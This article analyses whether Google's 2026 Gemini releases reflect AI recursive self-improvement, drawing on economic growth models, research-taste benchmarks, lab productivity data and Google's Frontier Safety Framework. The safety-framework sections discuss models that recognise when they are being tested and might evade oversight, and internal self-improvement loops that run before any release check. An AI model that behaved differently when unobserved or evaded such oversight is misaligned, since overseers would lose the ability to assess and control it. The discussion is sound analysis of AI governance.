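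Sekhon acknowledged the danger of an "air pocket", in which companies spend the money and the revenue never comes. But a company that needs RSI to justify its budget has a reason to see signs of it in its own work, so the claims that followed need technical evidence, even if the people making them are sincere.

### What Kavukcuoglu said in November

Google's clearest statement came almost three months after the Fortune article. Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind since August, discussed RSI on the laboratory's podcast on November 19. The episode description on moon.fm (2026) calls RSI "the topic on everyone's mind". Ten days later, the Financial Times published an interview in which he linked Gemini's recent gains and faster releases to advances in RSI, according to *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026). *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International,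 2026) also reported that he considered these advances a major factor.

Shao had read this connection between speed and self-improvement into Google's remarks in September. Kavukcuoglu's confirmation makes that interpretation more plausible, but it came after Google had moved on to Gemini 4 and does not establish that the loops were already a major reason for the summer's Flash releases.

The Gemini 4 releases are also weaker evidence of recursion than the Flash releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counted four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18 (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon), a faster pace than four Flash models in 106 days. But according to 羅, Carbon is for difficult work that needs long reasoning, Hydrogen is for quick everyday tasks, and Neon is in between. A company can produce several variants like these from one generation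 of research. The Flash models were at least successive versions, each based on the one before.

Faisal wrote that AI systems help Google's researchers to design architectures, adjust settings, generate training data and find faults in the next models. These tasks make up much of the work of building a model, but the list does not show how much of each the AI does. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) made the more striking claim that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next versions of Gemini. If so, Google has given AI some control over which experiments to run, which shapes the whole research programme. But the claim is second-hand, and "part" could mean anything from 1% to most of the computing power.

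Some coverage went further than Kavukcuoglu did. The Arabic version of the interview, موريس (2026), is headlined *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* ("DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves"), which leaves out the researchers. According to Faisal, Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own, and said that Google would never fully remove human oversight, so that systems more capable than people do not get out of control. He was therefore using "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which people still take part, whereas the full version would need hardly any human guidance.

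## How to tell recursive self-improvement from a fast release schedule

People use "self-improvement" for at least four processes, which differ in what they change. Google could therefore be right that its models help to improve themselves, even if it hasn't achieved recursive self-improvement in the full sense.

| Process | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying an answer | The answer | A model runs the program it has written, sees an error and tries again |
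| An agent repairing its own code | The agent's tools or instructions, but not the model | A coding agent rewrites the script it uses to search files |
| AI speeding up research that people lead | The next model, through work that people choose and judge | AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training time by 1% |
| AI producing successors that are better at producing successors | The next model, and the ability to build the one after it | No complete example yet |

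Retrying answers and repairing an agent's code can both raise a benchmark score, but the gains are limited because the model stays the same. AI that speeds up human-led research does lead to a better model, but it may raise the pace of progress only once. If an assistant makes a team twice as fast, models arrive twice as fast, but the pace rises no further unless the next assistant is more helpful. Full RSI has no such built-in limit.

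But even complete automation would not guarantee that progress speeds up. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disagree, because a fully automated laboratory can slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. They prefer to ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

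### A model of accelerating progress

Economists describe this contest between better researchers and harder problems with an equation that Charles Jones developed in 1995 for technology in general:

*g* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is software capability, or how much useful AI work a laboratory can get from a fixed amount of hardware.
- *g* is the growth rate of *A*.
- *R* is research effort, including both people and AI systems that do the same work.
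- λ (lambda) is the return on extra effort. It is usually between 0 and 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling *R* raises *g* by 41%.
- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, *g* falls by 29% each time *A* doubles, unless research effort grows.
- *c* is a constant that sets the units.

While people do all the research, a laboratory has to keep hiring just to maintain its growth rate. AI could change this, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If AI does all the research, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

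*g* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β).

Progress then accelerates only if λ is greater than β, even though AI is building its own successors without human help. Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last (2^−0.2 ≈ 0.87), so the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months. Ten doublings, which multiply *A* by about a thousand, take less than six years. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take about 20 years.

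Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite capability in under eight years, so the equation must fail at some point. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that end when AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding. For example, if a program already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

### Published estimates

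Researchers cannot observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β from past progress. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the ratio equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. A ratio of 1 means efficiency has doubled each time research effort doubled. If the ratio is above 1, an AI that did all the research would improve at an accelerating rate.

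*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) makes the best-known case that the ratio could be high enough for the feedback loop to overcome diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares Eth and Davidson's estimate with a new one and with earlier work by Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

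| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

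Most of the central values are slightly above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. The result also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli divides yearly growth in efficiency (0.92) by yearly growth in laboratory staff (0.86), both on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power and assume that research inputs triple every year, which is 1.10 on the same scale. Dividing 0.92 by 1.10 gives 0.84, which changes the predicted acceleration to a slowdown.

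Tadepalli also argues that a high ratio is not enough. The standard model treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough first-year students could replace a brilliant scientist. Tadepalli finds that implausible and separates the cost of running AI on tasks it can already do from the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only the cost falls, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. If only the range of tasks grows, the laboratory must spread the same computing power over more work.

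In Tadepalli's simulations, both improved fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of cases. Tadepalli chose the ranges behind these cases to span the published evidence, so the 49% should not be read as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. None of the cases in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

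### Whether hardware would hold AI back

These estimates leave out a serious objection, which is that researchers test ideas by training models, and training takes chips that better software cannot replace. If a laboratory gained a million automated researchers but no new chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) expresses this objection through the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more thought can make up for fewer experiments, for instance through better choices of what to test. The supply of chips limits how far research effort can grow if σ is below 1. The table shows how much research effort would grow if the number of chips stayed the same and the two inputs started with equal weight.

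| Increase in research labour | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had bought much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that staff and computing power were good substitutes.

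However, the largest models had also grown, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at about zero, which would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments. Both estimates use the same 27 observations, and whether a software-only explosion is plausible depends on which one is right.

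The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. They warned that their second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio had changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development computing on final training runs in 2024 and the other 90% on experiments. The categories may not match exactly, but that ratio of research to training is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed.

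Eth and Davidson found possible ways around both the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a new model. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs cheaper, so AI could keep shortening them as it improves. This argument is good if small experiments predict what will work in large models, but much weaker if each new generation needs tests at its own scale.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the loop was not yet strong enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. That would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), their measure of capability, to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points in a little over a year, and its staff reported becoming four times as productive, or only about 9% more productive per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the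 true rate may have been lower. But Cunningham and colleagues think the rate has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What the Flash release gaps can show

The gaps between Google's Flash releases were 63, 23 and 20 days. The equation is about the time *A* takes to double, and there is no evidence that any of the three updates doubled it. The ratio of the last two gaps, 20 ÷ 23 = 0.87, matches the accelerating example above by coincidence and is not evidence of RSI. Treating the first two gaps as doubling times would give λ − β ≈ 1.45, which is impossible in the model because λ is at most 1 and β is positive.

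There are also only three gaps, and in random order they would shrink each time in one case out of six. Google chose the release dates, and a company can halve its release gap by shipping the same improvements in two parts. Flash's average gain per day on SWE-Bench Pro stayed steady between releases, which fits that explanation.

The faster gains on DeepSWE after July give the acceleration theory more support. But the gains peaked with 3.7 Flash, and Google's claim that loops refined the model applies only to the next release, 3.8 Flash. Gains slowed with 3.8 Flash even on a log-odds scale, which adjusts for points being harder to gain near the top of a test. This doesn't refute Google's claim, because a self-reinforcing process can have a slow month.

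None of these gains are adjusted for Google's research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading laboratories was growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If Google's research inputs were tripling every year, they would have grown by about 38% during the 106 days (3^(106/365) ≈ 1.38). The actual growth could be quite different, especially for Flash, because Google was moving people to coding. Part of 3.8 Flash's gain also came from using more tokens per task.

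AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and laboratories began to focus more on reinforcement learning. Anthropic later found an upward bend in the scores of its own models. In its notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic attributed the bend to advances by human researchers, not to AI. It adds that such a trend is backward-looking, because a model's score reflects the work that went into it, not what the model will contribute to its successor.

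### Data that would separate the explanations

Several explanations for the Flash releases could be true at once, but they predict different results.

| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| AI agents improved the research | A larger gain per unit of research computing with the loop than without it |
| Each model was better at improving the next | A growing advantage when newer models run the same loop |
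| Google added staff or chips | More progress in total, but not per researcher or per unit of computing |
| The models did more work per answer | A smaller lead when both models have the same budget per task |
| Google released smaller updates | Shorter gaps, but the same gain per day |

Comparing teams with and without the loop would show whether AI helped. To find out whether the process was recursive, Google would also have to change which model runs the loop while keeping everything else the same. For example, a team working without agents might improve a test model by 2 points with a fixed amount of computing power, compared with 3 points when 3.7 Flash runs the loop and 3.6 when 3.8 Flash does. That would mean the loop makes research more productive and the newer model is 20% better at running it. The computing budget would have to include the agents' own tokens, because otherwise a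 loop could seem more productive just by using more computing power.

That 20% would still have to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding improvements. Google would need to repeat the experiment over several generations to see whether the gain per unit of computing grows or shrinks.

Cunningham and colleagues also want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The ideal experiment would give teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but that is expensive. Companies could more cheaply ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Google's announcements for the Flash models contain none of these figures.

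### TasteVal: models against human researchers

One experiment outside Google holds the work constant while changing the model. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models released since 2023 on eight open-ended problems in AI research. It aims to measure "research taste", which it defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it covers only the last two because every model receives the same problems.

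The tested model acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result, so a model cannot score well just by being a better programmer. Each attempt may use 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip and last up to 120 hours. The researcher sees scores on one dataset, but its final score comes from another that it never sees.

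Jaffe and Sherburn keep the real tasks secret but describe one they did not use. The researcher has to select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The pool contains more than a billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, and all nine languages count equally in the score. A sensible first experiment would give each language an equal share without filtering, as a baseline for later experiments.

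For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, at least two per task, and kept the best attempt on each. Their main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best human needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, whereas doubling had previously taken 14 months. These results are much better evidence than three release dates that AI is becoming a better researcher, because all the models worked on the same kind of problem with the same budget.

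The models' final scores, however, show no clear acceleration. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two results are compatible because research has diminishing returns. If an expert's result improves by only a tenth between hour 20 and hour 40, a model that is a tenth better than the expert at hour 20 has a multiplier of 2. Models were reaching good results much sooner, but their final results were improving more slowly.

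The models also did not come up with fundamentally new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to sort 540 final submissions by originality. It found no main component that was new to the literature in these submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human submissions contained no such inventions either, and 92% of them tuned or combined known methods. The tasks and the 40-hour budget may have favoured such work. The result shows that current models can do a lot of useful research without inventing anything, but not whether they can find a major new idea once known methods stop producing improvements.

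The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest human researchers measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Without such checks, a loop like Google's can build on lucky results. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, but it suggests that the models depend on a clear target.

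Cunningham and colleagues left research taste out of their calculation. Jaffe and Sherburn found that adding it could make progress self-sustaining under most of that model's assumptions. The result assumes that taste improves as fast at the scale of a real laboratory as it does in their tasks, and that AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people, self-sustaining progress is much harder to reach. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, because their tasks use one chip and give quick feedback, while real laboratories train models on many thousands of chips.

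### Measurements from inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more than Google about how much AI contributes to their research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better or more useful.

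Giving each model the same test allows a clearer comparison. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The 52-fold gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. But since the program stayed the same, Claude clearly became much better at this kind of work.

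Anthropic also asked a team of agents to work on an open safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

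The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A model that can often improve on a bad decision is useful as an adviser, but these results do not support letting it run a research programme alone.

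OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much the company's research staff used coding agents. Before June, the agents worked less in total than the staff did. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These figures show how heavily OpenAI relied on agents, but they don't measure what the agents achieved, because eight hours spent on a failed approach still count as a full workday.

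The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot too, so the agents may not account for the whole increase. Chips still seem to have been scarce that month. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power for experiments on that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Researchers shifted about 85% of the freed computing power to other work. They evidently had plenty of other experiments to run, as one would expect if the hardware objection is right.

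It is hard to tell how much faster AI progresses when researchers work faster. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It contrasts this with a claim by Anthropic which implies that researchers would have to work around 40 times as fast. This eightfold disagreement makes the poll nearly useless for measuring RSI, even if every answer was accurate.

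The most useful overall estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not be surprising. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, which implies that AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old one. This large effect came mainly from AI helping researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

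### The work that people still do

OpenAI sorts AI research into stages, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Evidence from TasteVal, Anthropic and OpenAI shows how the work was divided between people and AI at most of these stages in 2026.

| Stage | What AI did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Very little high-level planning | Set research priorities |
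| Designing | Planned experiments for a given problem | Chose the problem and how to score it |
| Building | Wrote most of the code | Directed and reviewed the work |
| Running | Monitored experiments and fixed faults | Decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model |
| Analysing | Interpreted results and suggested next steps | Judged which results and ideas to pursue |

Even at the stages where AI did most of the work, people often had to step in. At OpenAI, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

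The remaining human work can limit the whole process. If AI does 80% of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project finishes only five times as fast (1 ÷ 0.2). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it. The company now also uses Claude to review code. Based on a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures.

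Choosing what to work on may be the hardest stage to automate, partly because it is hard to measure. Anthropic built a separate benchmark, TASTE, from 92 pairs of safety research proposals, where the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time, even though Anthropic had looked for cases where experts agree. An automated loop would need a way to score these choices, and people have not agreed on one.

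## What Google's safety framework asks of models that speed up AI research

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the laboratory tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. It includes rules for deciding when AI that speeds up AI research becomes dangerous. Google published the first version in May 2024 and version 3.1 on April 17, 2026, a month before it released Gemini 3.5 Flash.

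The framework covers four areas of risk. In three of them, people misuse a model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate others on a large scale. The fourth combines machine-learning research with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google worries about research ability because it could make the other risks worse. Someone who stole a model good at AI research could use it to build a more dangerous one.

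### Tracked and critical levels

Most of the framework deals with critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. In April, Google added tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google tests each new frontier model against the five critical and two tracked levels before the model's first release outside the company.

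Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. A model that crosses it may reach the critical level before the next full round of tests, so Google examines how close the model is and draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but Google may instead move the threshold if it considers the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant.

When a model reaches a tracked or critical level, Google must develop safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk. An internal governance body must accept that risk before Google releases the model. For a critical level, Google also writes a safety case, which sets out its argument that the severe risk is now acceptably low so that others can assess it. Google also recommends a level of security against theft of the model's parameters.

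Development does not automatically stop when a model reaches a level. In the research area, Google needs adequate safeguards before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk use inside the company, but it can keep developing the model without them if it considers the parameters secure enough. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels but criticised the new governance section as thin and the framework's external accountability as limited.

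### The two levels for AI research

Google's safety framework sets two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and this has resulted in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

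Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for these levels than for any of the misuse levels, and the strongest for automation. Someone who stole a model that can automate research and had enough computing power could quickly reach capabilities far beyond the other critical levels. Google recommends less security for acceleration than for automation because it expects the speedup to come from whole systems of models and workflows, so the stolen parameters alone would be less useful.

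To judge whether a model is near either of the two research levels, Google may use information about its own progress in AI research as well as tests of the model. It can do this because it does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research. In the misuse areas, its testers have to allow for attackers who may try harder than they do to get dangerous help from a model.

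Google does not define "substantially" or say which historical rates it means. METR's figures imply a roughly 1.8-fold speedup for Anthropic, which would be hard to dismiss under Google's definition but could still be disputed because of this vague wording.

Other developers also use thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies. In the 2025 versions, Anthropic had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and OpenAI's highest threshold was fully automated research. One sign of reaching OpenAI's threshold would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. That figure is easier to check than Google's "substantially", but it is a much higher bar.

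### What Google found in 3.7 Flash

Google tested 3.7 Flash under the April framework and concluded that it had reached none of the seven levels. The table combines the framework's definitions with the results in Google's model card for 3.7 Flash.

| Area | Level | What a model at this level can do | Result for 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | Not reached |
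| CBRN | Critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| Cyber | Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| Manipulation | Critical | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, with severe harm | Below the alert threshold |
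| Misalignment | Tracked | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that it might significantly undermine human control | Not reached |
| AI research | Critical (acceleration) | Speed up AI progress substantially when people use it in research | Below the alert threshold |
| AI research | Critical (automation) | Replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at similar cost | Not reached |

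Google gave the result for AI research in one sentence, writing that 3.7 Flash can complete individual coding tasks but "lacks the independence" to link them into a whole research workflow without human help. The card gives no scores for the tests behind this conclusion and refers readers to a separate safety report.

This is a good reason to rule out the automation level but only weak evidence against acceleration, because a model can make researchers faster without running a whole project. AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's models both sped up work that people still directed. Google may well have had better evidence that 3.7 Flash was not accelerating its research much, such as measurements of its own progress, but the card includes none.

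The CBRN results are closer to the limit. Some of the experts who tested 3.7 Flash got accurate and actionable information from it for every step of two harmful scenarios. Google still placed the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and experts had to steer it towards some of the details. It ruled out the lower, tracked level because the model lacked the expert knowledge to complete the scenarios that mattered most. These two explanations are hard to reconcile unless Google tested different scenarios for each level.

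In the misalignment tests, 3.7 Flash could recognise when it was being tested but could not get around the restrictions. It was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at understanding its situation and about as good at evading oversight. Its ability to recognise tests somewhat weakens all the other results, because such a model might behave differently when it isn't being tested. Google did not report such a difference in 3.7 Flash.

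### How 3.8 Flash could improve without a "material" change

Google did not report a full set of framework results for 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind wrote in the model card that, compared with 3.7 Flash, it "does not have meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the framework's areas. Because 3.7 Flash had not reached any of the framework's levels, Google was confident that 3.8 Flash was also unlikely to do so. On the same day, Google advertised substantial gains in coding and reasoning and described loops that recursively refined the model.

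These statements can all be true. The launch post covered work that customers want done, while the framework covers how close a model is to causing serious harm. A model can become much better at repairing software without giving a novice more help with a biological weapon. In the misuse areas, a model that people wrote by hand would also be as dangerous as one that agents refined in a loop, if both had the same abilities.

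That explanation does not cover the acceleration level, which depends on what people have done with a model. If Google used 3.7 Flash to run the loops that refined 3.8 Flash, the results would be evidence about 3.7 Flash. Such evidence could also appear after a model's release. If researchers found a better way to use a model that had passed its tests in August, the unchanged model could reach the acceleration level in October.

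Google's statements about AI research are still compatible if the loops had only a small effect. An agent that saves a team three days on one Flash update has helped refine a model without substantially changing the pace of AI progress. The modest differences between 3.7 and 3.8 Flash fit this reading. If the model card is right, then the launch post is not evidence that RSI was close.

Google's statements about cybersecurity are harder to reconcile. Gemini 3.7 Flash had already crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google then trained 3.8 Flash rigorously in cybersecurity but says the model's abilities in this area did not increase materially. The training may have taught skills that are more useful for repairing software than for attacking it, or Google may have run tests that showed little change. Neither model's card includes the cybersecurity scores that would have settled the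 question.

### Three-week releases and inherited results

Under the framework, Google can treat successive versions as one model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. After each round of post-training, Google checks whether the new version has improved. It considers the model's origin, size and benchmark scores, and may also run light versions of its danger tests. Google needs to repeat the full assessment only if the improvement is material and could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

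Google had used inherited results before, but in a safer direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind relied on tests of Gemini 3 Pro for Gemini 3 Flash, because Flash was the less capable of the two. If the stronger model is below a limit, the weaker one probably is too. Gemini 3.8 Flash inherited its results from a weaker model. Let *r* stand for a model's dangerous capability in one area and *L* for the critical level. The inference from 3.7 to 3.8 Flash then works only if

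*r*(3.8) − *r*(3.7) < *L* − *r*(3.7).

The right-hand side is the safety margin that 3.7 Flash had left. If the critical level is 100 on an invented scale and 3.7 Flash scores 92, a gain of 8 points would bring its successor to the critical level. If 3.7 Flash scores 50, Google can be much less precise about what changed. The inference is therefore weakest for CBRN and cyber, where 3.7 Flash had already crossed an alert threshold, and stronger for manipulation.

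Small updates could also add up to a large change, so under the framework Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment. Suppose Google considers a gain of 10 points material and each new version gains 4. The third update would be 12 points above the last assessed version and would trigger a new assessment. If Google compared each version only with the one before, it would never test again. The 3.8 card's comparison with 3.7 Flash follows the rule, because Google had tested 3.7 Flash itself.

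The more practical difficulty is time, because Google had 20 days between the two releases and its most informative tests involve people. Experts try to get weapons information from the model, and volunteers talk to it in studies of manipulation. Automated tests are much easier to repeat every three weeks but may miss what a determined expert would find. If progress is fast, Google can run the full tests more often or lower its alert thresholds, but the framework does not require it to do so at any particular pace.

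Training can change how a model behaves even when its measured abilities stay nearly the same. In 2025, Fortune reported an AI governance expert's warning that fine-tuned versions of a model can behave very differently from the original. When Google repeated its automated checks of ordinary content safety for 3.8 Flash, one result had changed a lot.

| Automated test | 3.7 Flash compared with 3.6 Flash | 3.8 Flash compared with 3.7 Flash | Better if |
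|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in text | +1.17 points | −0.4 | Lower |
| Safety in several languages | −0.48 | +5.4 | Lower |
| Safety with images | No change | 0.0 | Lower |
| Tone | −0.47 | +0.2 | Higher |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.84 | +1.1 | Lower |

On the multilingual test, 3.8 Flash was 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor. Google acknowledged that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly". The card does not give the starting rate, so readers can't judge whether "slightly" is fair. An increase from 2% to 7.4% would mean nearly four times as many failures, while an increase from 40% to 45.4% would mean about an eighth more.

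Google expects such automated results to vary, so its staff also review the flagged responses by hand. They found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" false alarms or not egregious. The same sentence appears in the card for 3.7 Flash, whose multilingual score had improved slightly, so it does not explain what went wrong in 3.8 Flash. Specialists outside the development team also attacked the model by hand and found that it met the child-safety requirements for launch and was generally at least as safe as 3.7 Flash.

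These tests measure whether a model follows Google's content policies, so the drop does not suggest that 3.8 Flash was near a critical level. But it does show how much one safety property could change in 20 days, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that others carry over.

### Loops that run before any release

Testing a model before its release protects the public from what customers might do with it, but if agents are improving models inside Google, some of the danger could come before release. A flawed model might pass its flaws on to its successor, or a laboratory might gain abilities much faster than anyone outside realises. Eth and Davidson argue that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even without more computing power. Tests at each public release would be a poor safeguard if Google developed several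 generations of models between releases.

Experts disagree about how likely this is. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, some observers see the growing use of AI in leading laboratories as a sign that full automation of AI research is coming, possibly with rapid progress that people struggle to understand or control. Others see it as a mundane extension of the software that researchers already use. What Google disclosed about its loops in September fits either view.

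The framework covers internal use. Google's September 2025 announcement of the previous version, quoted by AI for Less Suffering, acknowledged that large-scale internal deployments "can also pose risk" once a model is advanced enough at AI research. The April version gives automating machine-learning research as an example of high-risk internal use. The governance body must approve such use in advance if the model is at a tracked or critical level in this area.

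But that duty begins only when Google finds that a model has reached one of the framework's levels. Google found that 3.7 Flash had reached none and inferred the same for 3.8 Flash, so the framework did not require special approval for loops that ran on either. A model's first full assessment is due by its first external release, so a model used only inside the company has no such deadline, though Google says it manages risks throughout development.

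Gemini 3.5 Pro shows how long this gap can last. Employees and selected customers used it, but Google never released it generally. Google can let small groups of trusted testers use a model without the full assessment if its governance body accepts the risk. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has no entry for 3.5 Pro between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, though Google may have tested the model thoroughly in private.

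### What Google reported about Argon

Google published much more about AI research with its next large model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and came out with the model's general release on October 13. Google assessed Argon against the framework's levels and also examined the risks of automated AI research as a whole. It reported two findings: "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

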